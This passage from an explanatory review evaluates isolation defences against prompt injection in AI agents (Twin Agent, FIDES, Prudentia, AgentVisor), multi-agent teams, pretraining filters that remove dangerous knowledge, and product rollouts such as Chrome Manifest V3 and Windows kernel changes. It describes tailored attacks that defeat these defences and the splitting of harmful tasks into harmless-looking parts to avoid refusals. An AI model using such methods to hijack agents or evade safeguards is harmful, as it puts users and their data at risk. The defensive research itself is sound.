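That user would also have been the most vulnerable, because attacks on the undivided agent succeeded in 92.4% of Slack cases and in none after the split. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an attacker targets one Slack task in a thousand. The split then prevents 0.92 successful attacks per thousand tasks but leaves about 240 more tasks uncompleted, so it is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more damage than about 260 completed tasks are worth. The theft of a customer database could plausibly do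 that much damage. In software repair the split lost no tasks, so it only has to prevent enough harm to cover its running costs.

### The hint budget

Hu and colleagues varied the maximum length of a hint, which they call its budget, from 50 to 200 characters, and also tried removing the limit. As the budget grew, the agent completed more repairs, but attacks also became more likely to succeed. The earlier model left out this link between useful crossings and spreading attacks. The completion rates are based on only 20 repairs, so a single repair changes the rate by five percentage points, and the attack rates are based on ten trials at each setting. These results are good evidence that the trade-off exists, but they can't establish the best length.

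A 100-character limit protects less well than allowing only numbers and fixed choices. A yes/no answer carries one bit of information, whereas 100 printable characters can carry more than 650. An order to delete a file needs perhaps 30 characters. The limit also applies to each hint separately, so a 30-step repair could send 3,000 characters across the boundary.

The design therefore relies on the observation that attackers seem to need long texts to talk the strongest current models into harmful actions. Hu and colleagues add two safeguards. Another model screens each hint for planted instructions, and the Safe Agent gets a standing reminder to treat hints as background information. Each reduced attack success, and the two together worked best. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might defeat the design.

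The researchers themselves tried a stronger attack, tailored to Twin Agent, and it succeeded in 11 of the 232 repairs, or 4.7%. When they repeated those 11 repairs five times each, the attack failed every time, so its success seems to have been partly luck. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 91%.

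With budgets of 50 or 100 characters, Twin Agent costs roughly twice as much to run as the undivided agent. The experiment also treats the project's existing code as trustworthy. The Safe Agent reads that code directly, so an instruction hidden in it would reach the agent without passing through a hint.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, an older method from computer security, limits what an agent may do according to where its data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in an agent called FIDES. Every piece of data in FIDES carries an integrity label, which is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read the data.

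When the agent combines data, the system combines their labels. The result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read it. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Cara. A language model can mix anything it has read into anything it writes, so the system gives each new output the combined label of everything in the model's context (the text it is working from).

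Before each tool call, conventional code compares the labels with a policy. One rule allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted text was in the context when the model decided on it. Another allows the agent to send data out only if every recipient has permission to read it. The check does not depend on the model's judgement, so fooling the model does not affect it.

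With labels alone, the first stranger's email that the agent reads makes its whole context untrusted, and from then on the policy blocks every consequential action. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted results with variable names, as in Willison's design, but leaves trusted ones visible. If the model needs something from a hidden text, it can query a quarantined model about it, or reveal the text and become subject to the resulting restrictions.

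How much this hinders an agent depends on the task. The steps for "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" are the same whatever the emails contain, but the steps for "If one of them proposes a meeting, put it in my calendar" depend on the emails' contents. Costa and colleagues call the second kind of task data-dependent. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks.

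The tasks were run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded, but none did when the policy was enforced. The policy also changed task completion in runs without attacks.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policy only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

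Average task completion, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, fell from 82% to 41% with labels and policy alone. Hiding the untrusted text raised it to 52%. Many of the banking failures were by design, because some tasks told the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want. The labels record where an instruction came from, so they cannot distinguish a bill the user wants to pay from one that a stranger planted.

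In travel, however, the policy alone did not reduce task completion, because many tasks use tools that it allows even after the agent has read untrusted text, provided no private data leaks. FIDES completed fewer travel tasks largely because GPT-4o handled the hidden names badly. It completed 41% of them with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

### Approvals and endorsements

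Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that figures like these leave out the main benefit of labels. Many commercial agents ask their users to approve consequential actions. A system that can prove an action complies with the policy can skip this approval, so labels can reduce interruptions as well as attacks.

They measure this in two ways. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of times the agent has to involve a person during the tasks it completes successfully. TCR@k is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most k such interventions per task, so TCR@0 is the share completed with no human help, and TCR@∞ is the share completed when a person will approve any number of actions.

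The agent Prudentia is built on FIDES. FIDES doesn't give its model the policy, so the model encounters a rule only by breaking it. Prudentia gives its model the rule for each tool and the current label of the model's context. Before revealing a hidden text, the model must explain why this is necessary and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text, which means vouching for its content. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs, each of which needs a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, the agent's context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, its label changes to "trusted", the context stays trusted, and the agent does all ten jobs without asking again. When no consequential action will follow, as when the user only wants to know what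 the email says, the agent reads it without asking.

Endorsing an email replaces ten decisions with one broader decision. A user who approves actions individually sees each one, but a user who endorses an email has to notice a malicious eleventh job among the ten real ones. If they miss it, the agent may carry it out unchecked. An endorsement and an individual approval each count as one intervention in the load, so the load may exaggerate how much effort an endorsement saves.

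*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compares four agents on AgentDojo, with results averaged over five runs. The basic agent has no labels and needs approval for every consequential action. The other three (the labelled agent, FIDES and Prudentia) need approval only when an action fails the policy check.

| Model | Agent | Completed, unlimited approvals | Completed, no approvals | Total interventions |
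|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 72.2% | 28.0% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | Labelled | 72.2% | 38.4% | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 50.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 61.4% | 42.5% | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | Basic | 62.5% | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | Labelled | 62.5% | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 64.3% | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 69.8% | 59.1% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Basic | 70.1% | 32.8% | 48.6 |
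| o4-mini | Labelled | 70.1% | 42.5% | 34.6 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 75.7% | 53.2% | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 73.2% | 59.4% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Labelled | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Kolluri and colleagues' table doesn't fully support their claim that Prudentia always needs fewer interventions than the other agents and completes at least as many tasks. On GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks than the basic agent and needed three times as many interventions as FIDES. On o4-mini, it completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES.

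The improvement on GPT-5 is still large. The basic agent needed about three interventions for every four tasks it completed, while Prudentia needed about one for every eleven. Prudentia requires a model to follow complicated rules about its own context, and the stronger model was evidently much better at this.

The extra planning takes computing time. On GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.4 cents with labels alone, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs. For most office work, a few cents would matter much less than an interruption.

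Prudentia was also tested on WASP, which consists of browsing tasks on imitations of the code-hosting site GitLab and the discussion site Reddit. Attackers had planted instructions in the posts. Across four models, the basic agent followed these instructions in 15–29% of the GitLab tests and 36–61% of the Reddit tests, while Prudentia never did. Prudentia needed no approvals, compared with 1.0 to 3.7 per task for the basic agent. It also completed more tasks than the basic agent in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, and the same number in the eighth. On Reddit with o3-mini, completion rose from 25.0% to 58.3%, because the planted instructions had often distracted the basic agent.

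Isolation appears to have no drawbacks on WASP, and even to help, but the tasks suit it unusually well. The user only wanted the agent to comment on a post or upvote it. Neither task depends on what the post says, so the agent never had to reveal hidden text.

### Did earlier comparisons overstate the cost?

Kolluri and colleagues object to how earlier studies measured the performance lost to isolation. Those studies scored the isolated agent with no human help, so any action that failed the policy check counted against it. They compared it with an undefended agent that could take any action, as though a person had approved each one. Kolluri and colleagues describe this as comparing the isolated agent's TCR@0 with the undefended agent's TCR@∞.

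In the table, FIDES on GPT-4o completes 50.3% of tasks under the old method, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent, a loss of 22 percentage points. If FIDES also gets unlimited approvals, it completes 56.3%, and the loss is still 16 points. The uneven comparison therefore explains only about a quarter of the loss on GPT-4o, which supplied most of the earlier FIDES results. The rest has other causes, such as the model's trouble with hidden names.

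The argument holds for the other three models. On GPT-5, FIDES trails by 15 points under the old method but leads by almost 7 when both agents have unlimited approvals. The same reversal occurs on o3-mini and o4-mini, by smaller margins.

The proposed comparison can mislead in the other direction. It assumes that the basic agent's user approves every consequential action, which is why that agent completes so few tasks without approvals. People who let an agent run unsupervised get its full completion rate without interruptions, along with the full risk of attack. For them, the old comparison is the relevant one, and it puts Prudentia's completion rate below the undefended agent's by 30 points on GPT-4o, 11 on o4-mini and 3 on o3-mini. On GPT-5 Prudentia loses nothing, since it completed 72.7% of the tasks with no human help and the undefended agent completed 72.3% with every action allowed.

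So much of the performance loss that earlier studies measured under isolation arose because they isolated a weaker model. The benefit of isolation is less certain, because Kolluri and colleagues ran the AgentDojo tasks without attacks and assumed that the policy and an attentive user would stop any that occurred. They recognise that people who face frequent requests start to approve them without reading. An agent that asks less often may get more careful answers, but the experiment had no human participants to test this.

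### Known attacks and short tasks

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent reads everything and proposes actions, and a second model checks each proposal against the user's request. The checking model never sees the raw untrusted text. Ying and colleagues report that attacks succeed in only 0.65% of cases, with an average loss of 1.45% in completed tasks. A low attack success rate can reflect weak attacks as much as a strong defence.

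The evaluation of AgentVisor used seven kinds of hand-written attack and left out attacks that a computer refines against its target. On AgentDojo, six of the seven kinds succeeded less than 4% of the time even against an agent with no defence, so most of the test could not show much improvement. The seventh succeeded 45% of the time. AgentVisor also gives the agent one chance to correct a rejected action, then runs the new version without checking it again. An attacker who knew this could tell the agent to propose the same harmful action twice. Someone writing an attack for a different system would have no reason to include that instruction.

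Tailored attacks are usually much stronger than untailored ones. Kolluri and colleagues cite research in which tailored attacks defeated a combination of two defences every time, and 12 other defences with similar ease. These defences were all meant to make attacks less likely to succeed, and none guaranteed protection. Tailored attacks also raised the success rate against Twin Agent from 0 to 4.7%. Even without tailoring, zero successes in 232 random attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.3%.

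FIDES and Prudentia are less exposed to this problem, since a better-worded attack can't change a label, but they depend on someone attaching the right labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The designer of a real system won't have a list of the attacks it will face, and may leave openings by marking too little data as untrusted or block more legitimate work by marking too much. In practice, attacks would probably succeed more often and agents would probably complete fewer tasks. The designs also assume that the tools are trustworthy, so they don't cover instructions hidden in a tool's description.

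The tasks were also short: agents in the Prudentia experiments took, on average, at most about 12 turns to finish an AgentDojo task and fewer than 9 to finish a WASP task. The best agents of 2026 work on far longer tasks and may read hundreds of documents from different sources during one task. Joining labels can only make them stricter, so each additional source may shrink the set of people allowed to read the result, and a single revealed text from a stranger can restrict every later step. The agent could start again with an empty context, ask for more endorsements or hide more of what it finds, but each takes away information or attention that a long task needs.

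## Experiments that divide abilities among models or agents

The experiments above divide an agent's authority without changing the underlying model. Drexler's proposal of many narrow services would also divide abilities. Researchers have approached this in two ways, by splitting one task among several agents and by training models that lack a particular kind of knowledge.

### One agent or a team

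*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work in parallel without exchanging messages, and software joins their answers at the end. A centralised team has a coordinator that hands out subtasks and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate each other directly. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents also exchange some messages directly. A typical team had three working agents.

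The first version of the study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks in all five arrangements, which makes 180 configurations. The latest version adds two sets of tasks with eight of the models (Anthropic had withdrawn the ninth), for a total of 260.

Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions, and matched their reasoning budgets at an average of 4,800 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Otherwise, a team might do better only because it reasoned more. The matching seems imperfect, however. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used more tokens of some kind.

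| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
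| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |

Averaged over all six sets of tasks, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely. The best team completed 81% more of the financial tasks than a single agent did, while teams completed 39% to 70% fewer of the planning tasks.

Records of individual runs suggest why the results differ so much. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting needed to be a separate job, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In the financial tasks, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and examined neither in depth. A team could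 study regulation, filings and operations at the same time, and the coordinator combined the findings.

Kim and colleagues' best-supported general result is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. They put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. This pattern fits most of the table, although decentralised teams still gained a little on office work. Their formula for choosing an arrangement was right for 87% of held-out configurations but did worse on newer models. For each of three models released later, it selected the hybrid team for web research, but another type of team did better.

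The study is weaker evidence about narrow specialists than about division of labour, because the agents in a team usually ran on the same model. In a small test of 13 teams that mixed different models, centralised teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. The financial tasks give some support to Tomašev and colleagues' idea that agents might together acquire abilities none has alone, but the test of mixed teams gives little.

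### What a handover loses

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes the arrangements by what each agent can see. A single agent keeps the whole history of its task, including every thought, action and result. A worker in a chain starts with its own subtask, a first observation and a message from the previous worker.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why such a message can lose information but never add any. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the message. The sender produces M from C, so M can't reveal anything about Y that C did not already contain. In the notation of information theory:

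I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a receiver has a method for choosing an answer from M. An agent that holds C could write the same message and apply the same method, so it would be right just as often. It could also use whatever the message left out. The lowest error rate achievable with C is therefore never higher than with M.

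Suppose one agent reads a 40-page contract and reports that the client must pay within 30 days. A second agent, writing a reminder about a late payment, needs to know whether interest is due. The contract covers this on page 31, but the first agent had no reason to mention it. The second agent can guess or ask, and asking uses part of the token budget. Dividing that budget also leaves each agent with less to work with. If three agents share 4,800 tokens equally, each has 1,600 for its own reasoning and all its messages.

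The inequality does not give the size of the loss. Tran and Kiela measured the loss on questions that require several linked facts, using four models and two sets of questions. With 500 tokens for thinking, a single agent answered 39.0% correctly on average, compared with 37.6% for a chain of agents and 38.0% for agents that debated. Teams that split the question into parallel parts answered 34.2% correctly. These differences are much smaller than the losses in Minecraft, perhaps because the agents did not have to keep track of a changing situation. With only 100 tokens, the chain did better than the single agent, but neither had enough tokens for useful reasoning.

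The argument also assumes that the single agent makes good use of everything it has read. Models often overlook facts in long or cluttered texts, so a short, relevant message may be more useful than the full record. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) weighs the benefit of a fresh context against what is lost at each handover. It also cites a proof that teams have a greater advantage as tasks become longer and broader. The proof is compatible with the single-agent argument because the two start from different assumptions about context and communication.

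The best size for a team is equally uncertain. Kim and colleagues concluded that, with a fixed budget, each agent can do too little reasoning once a team has more than three or four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams building web applications and found that the number of tokens used per agent was lowest at around eight agents. This measures efficiency and doesn't establish that eight agents build the best software.

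The comparison with an agent that sees everything may not be relevant to security. *PACE* (2026) notes that the information argument need not hold when a task requires separate contexts or sandboxed execution. In a design like Twin Agent, the acting model must not see everything, so what matters is how little information a message can carry before performance drops. Short hints were enough in Twin Agent, but they may not be enough in an ordinary chain, where the sender usually can't see what the receiver has already done.

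### Errors are not attacks

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's summary of the scaling study, presents the arrangement of agents as a safety feature. It reports that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator, and describes this measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

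According to the latest version of the study, these two figures estimate the extra computing work caused by failures of coordination. They can't refer to wrong answers, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks overall, so even a team that failed every task would have less than twice as many failures. The study's separate ratio for failed tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other features of the teams, the measure of extra computing work had no clear effect of its own on success.

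A coordinator caught some kinds of mistake. Agents in centralised teams forgot an established fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% in independent teams. But more communication created new failures. In hybrid teams, 12.4% of cases involved misread messages, conflicting assignments or similar problems, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

Kim and colleagues did not measure protection against an attacker. They divided the agents to improve performance, gave every arrangement the same tools and planted no hostile text. A coordinator that notices a wrong sum might still obey an instruction that a hijacked worker passes on. The study is good evidence about how division can reduce or increase benefit, but provides little evidence about how much harm it prevents.

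### Keeping knowledge out of a model

If every agent in a team runs on the same general model, each still has all of that model's abilities. To remove an ability, developers have to change the model itself. They usually try this after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. They train the model to refuse certain requests, or apply "unlearning" methods meant to erase the relevant knowledge. A small amount of further training often brings the knowledge back, so several groups have tried to keep it from spreading through the model from the start.

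The most direct method is to filter the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material related to biological threats. Their software flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In the other version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restored nearly half of them because it judged them harmless, which suggests that a simple word list can remove a lot of useful text.

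In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. If an article on cell biology contains two sentences about treating a disease, their method either hides those sentences from the model or stops it from learning to predict them, and keeps the rest.

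Other researchers train the model on all the text but confine some of what it learns to one part of the network. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), text labelled as biology changes only a small reserved part. The researchers switch that part off when the model trains on text that is clearly about something else, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Uncertain text can change the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

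Wrong labels do less harm with this method than with filtering, because a model learns from the whole of any document that the filter misses. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on the same subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a small bilingual model. The model had trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but the network that remained after the removal had learned only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens.

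Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects by adding a small module to the network for each one. Text about viruses always trains the virology module, but trains the shared network only some of the time. The provider can later switch each module on or off, so a vaccine laboratory could use the virology module while the public could not.

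| Study | Largest model | Knowledge removed | What remained of it | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to threats | Chance level when the model had to judge each answer separately | None observed on unrelated tasks |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | About chance level on medical exams | None noticeable in biology or other subjects |
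| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Less than after filtering, at equal general ability | Equivalent to 5–6% less training |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Specialist subjects, including virology and cybersecurity | Close to that of a filtered model | Small |

Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford's largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one 30th. Roland and colleagues also found that the gap in removed subjects widened as models grew, while it stayed small in other subjects. These results are encouraging, but all these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none of the tests measured whether a person could carry out a real attack.

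### The useful knowledge next door

Subjects overlap, so removing a model's knowledge of one can weaken its knowledge of related ones. When Shilov and colleagues filtered biology articles out of the training data, the model also became worse at predicting text on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A stricter filter that also removed articles on those subjects made the model even worse at them. Their own method harmed performance on these subjects more than the first filter but less than the stricter one, and it removed more biology knowledge than either.

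Finer filters remove less related knowledge along with their target. For the same loss of medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford's models kept more biology when the filter removed tokens rather than whole documents. But broad exams may miss losses in narrow specialities, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests do not detect.

The knowledge targeted for removal may also be valuable. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their filtered models' answers to health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct. A hospital would lose most of the benefit of such a model. Removable modules avoid this loss for approved users, provided someone can decide whom to approve.

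These methods require relatively little extra computation. O'Brien and colleagues' reviewing model used 0.83% as much computation as training did. Offering five versions of a model through filtering requires five training runs, while Roland and colleagues' method requires one. In their test on children's stories, the shared part of the modular model performed like an ordinary model given 94% as much training. In a separate test with a larger share of specialist text, the figure stayed at around 88% as the number of modules rose from four to twenty.

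An earlier experiment, reported in *Memorization Sinks* (2025), was less successful. The researchers confined what a model learned from repeated passages to a reserved set of units. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before those units were removed, and removing them made it worse still. The comparison is limited because repeated passages are not a subject like biology, and because Shilov and colleagues train the rest of the network to work with the reserved part switched off. Still, the result shows that confining knowledge to one part of a model does not guarantee that it can be removed without damaging the rest.

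### Retraining and open books

Removal during pre-training is much harder to undo than unlearning. Shilov and colleagues' model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 13 million for a model that had gone through a leading unlearning method. The model trained with the strict filter also needed 92 million, and the one trained with the weaker filter needed 85 million. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because the models, subjects and tests differ.

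Ten thousand steps is still not much retraining. O'Brien and colleagues' retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and they acknowledge that anyone able to run the first hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the harmless collection they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. Roland and colleagues tried only about half a million tokens, and they expect that using more would restore part of the missing knowledge.

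A model can also draw on text it is given, even if it did not learn the material in training. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. An additional safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, prevented this, but none of their defences withstood retraining combined with supplied text. An agent with a search tool might therefore find information that its developers had kept out of its training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this can also be useful, because a provider could give trusted users a model connected to a restricted library. They add that if a dangerous text is easy to find, people can read it without a model's help.

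### Combining models

A safety test of one model can't establish what someone could do with several. In 2024 Jones and colleagues argued that people could misuse combinations of models that were each safe alone. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that using a weak and a strong model together gave a misuser a modest advantage on questions about cyberattacks and a larger one on questions about biology. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that a model with safeguards could help bring out harmful abilities in an open model, which could then be used without the first.

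*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examines a related weakness in single agents. All seven agents refused harmful tasks far less often, and completed more of them, when given the tasks in parts that each looked harmless. On the study's own tasks, the agents refused between 1.8% and 6.2% of the divided versions. Refusals caused most of the failures on undivided tasks, whereas almost all the failures on divided tasks came from a lack of ability.

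That change gives removal an advantage over refusal, because an agent can't supply knowledge it doesn't have, however harmless the request looks. The advantage disappears if another available model has the knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, the missing passage came from a scientific paper, but a filtered model could use a passage written by another model in the same way.

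## Product rollouts, surveys and usage records

Controlled experiments on agents leave out how people react to a boundary. When a company changes a boundary in a product with millions of users, records of the change show how developers rewrite their software, attackers look for other routes, and some users switch the protection off. Chrome's developers assigned users to groups of equal size for Site Isolation, but companies rarely do this, and much of the data comes from the company that sells the product.

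### Chrome's restrictions on extensions

A browser extension is a small program that adds a function to a browser, such as blocking advertisements. Many extensions have permission to read and change every page the user visits. Each extension comes with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the extension needs. Google's third set of rules for extensions, Manifest V3, removes several powers they had under V2.

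The most disputed change affects ad blockers. When a page loads, the browser sends separate requests for its text, pictures, scripts and advertisements. Under V2, an extension could intercept each request and run its own code to determine whether to let it through. Under V3, an ordinary extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, such as "block everything from this address", and Chrome applies them. An ad blocker can therefore work without access to the user's traffic, but it can only do what the rule format allows. V3 also bans extensions from running code downloaded from elsewhere, and Chrome may shut down an extension's background process when it is idle.

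Developers of ad blockers expected serious losses. In 2019, the draft of V3 allowed each extension up to 30,000 rules. Raymond Hill, the developer of uBlock Origin, warned that year that his extension could no longer exist if such rules became the only way to block requests. Google later raised the limits.

*Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared the V2 and V3 versions of four widely used ad blockers on several samples of websites with ads. The V3 versions showed no statistically significant loss in blocking ads or trackers, and some blocked slightly more trackers. Testing both versions on the same sites is better than comparing results from different years, because websites constantly change their advertising.

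Hill was still right about his own product. Chrome dropped support for V2 in 2025, so the original uBlock Origin no longer runs there, and its replacement, uBlock Origin Lite, has fewer functions. Counting blocked advertisements doesn't measure the loss of functions that only some users relied on. The four ad blockers also had developers willing to rewrite them, so the result can't be generalised to abandoned extensions. The average user kept most of the benefit partly because other people did years of unpaid or commercial work to restore it.

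### Whether malicious extensions declined

Google also wanted V3 to make extensions safer. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) tested this by converting 517 malicious V2 extensions to V3 and running them. After conversion alone, 154 (30%) still worked. Adding a manifest declaration that lets web pages load an extension's files raised the number to 290 (56%).

The new rules stopped 70% of the old attacks as written, but only 44% after a small change to the attacks. Even the lower figure probably overstates the protection, since criminals who profit from an attack have reason to try harder than a researcher with 517 extensions to convert. V3 still lets an extension with the right permissions read and alter pages, because translation tools and password managers need to do so, and that access is enough to steal what a user types.

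By December 2025 attackers had adapted. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes malicious V3 extensions that pose as AI tools and misuse the permissions V3 still allows. Its evidence includes counts of new variants and of users who installed the extensions. These counts show that the attacks continued, but not whether there were fewer than there would have been under V2. Public interest in AI tools grew over the same years, which gave criminals a new disguise and many more potential victims.

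Changes in the Chrome Web Store's checks are another confound. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) found that 86% of the extensions that broke the store's rules were extremely similar to ones the store had already examined, and that such extensions took months or years to disappear. Commercial anti-malware programs detected only 1% of the extensions the store had flagged as malware, so a count of malicious extensions depends heavily on which detector is used. If the store improved its checks, recorded cases could rise while the real number fell.

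By late 2026, V3 had been Chrome's only extension format for more than a year. The loss of blocking was small in a fair comparison. V3 may plausibly have reduced harm, because some attacks no longer work, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other changes.

### Security software in the Windows kernel

The second rollout concerns security programs that look for signs of attack on a company's computers. They need to track which other programs start, which files those programs open and what settings those programs change. On Windows, security programs have traditionally done part of this work in the kernel, which has full control of the machine. Code in the kernel can check an action before it happens, start before most malware does and resist attempts to switch it off.

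CrowdStrike's Falcon is one such product. Its kernel driver reads data files that describe new kinds of attack, and CrowdStrike updates these files often so that customers don't have to wait for a new version of the program. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty file. According to CrowdStrike, the new data referred to a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20. The driver tried to read the missing value from memory it was not supposed to access, and Windows crashed.

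CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that already had it crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*. The social and economic damage was far out of proportion to this share because many of the companies that used CrowdStrike provided critical services.

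The fault reached all the computers through the same update service rather than spreading from one to another. This matches the case in the earlier loss model where a shared fault opens every compartment at once. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) attributes the crash to an update that CrowdStrike had not properly tested. Better testing, or sending the file to a few thousand machines first, could have prevented most of the damage without any change to the kernel.

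### What Microsoft has moved out of the kernel

Microsoft also worked on the boundary. It met security companies in September 2024, and Watkiss, in *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change*, recalls that they discussed kernel design and how vendors release updates. A trial version followed in 2025. A Microsoft vice president told CRN, in *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, that it was a minimal early product, and vendors could choose whether to use it.

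The Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, code supplied by Microsoft monitors events inside the operating system and reports them to the security product, which runs outside the kernel like an ordinary program. The product can then have Windows block an event. The first release covers files, running programs, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks the resources programs are using. If a security product or one of its rules prevents Windows from starting properly, built-in recovery tools are meant to restore the machine.

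This is privilege separation like OpenSSH's, with Microsoft's code as the monitor. The change moves less out of the kernel than some headlines suggest. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers, and that a security program outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the computer down or apply a wrong rule. A rule that blocks every program from starting would be a disaster wherever it ran, although recovery should be easier if it ran outside the kernel.

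Adoption has barely begun. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to support the platform in one product each by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's version and a preview for Microsoft's own Defender are due in early 2027. The other vendors on Microsoft's list plan to follow in the first half of that year.

Security vendors disagree about what they would lose by leaving the kernel entirely. ThreatDown's *Microsoft might kick security vendors out of the Windows kernel* warned that less access to the kernel could make security products less effective. Bitdefender, which helped to shape the new platform, welcomes it as an alternative foundation. CrowdStrike, whose driver caused the outage, evidently does not regard the platform as a full replacement, because its technology chief describes it as a way to "augment" protection in the kernel.

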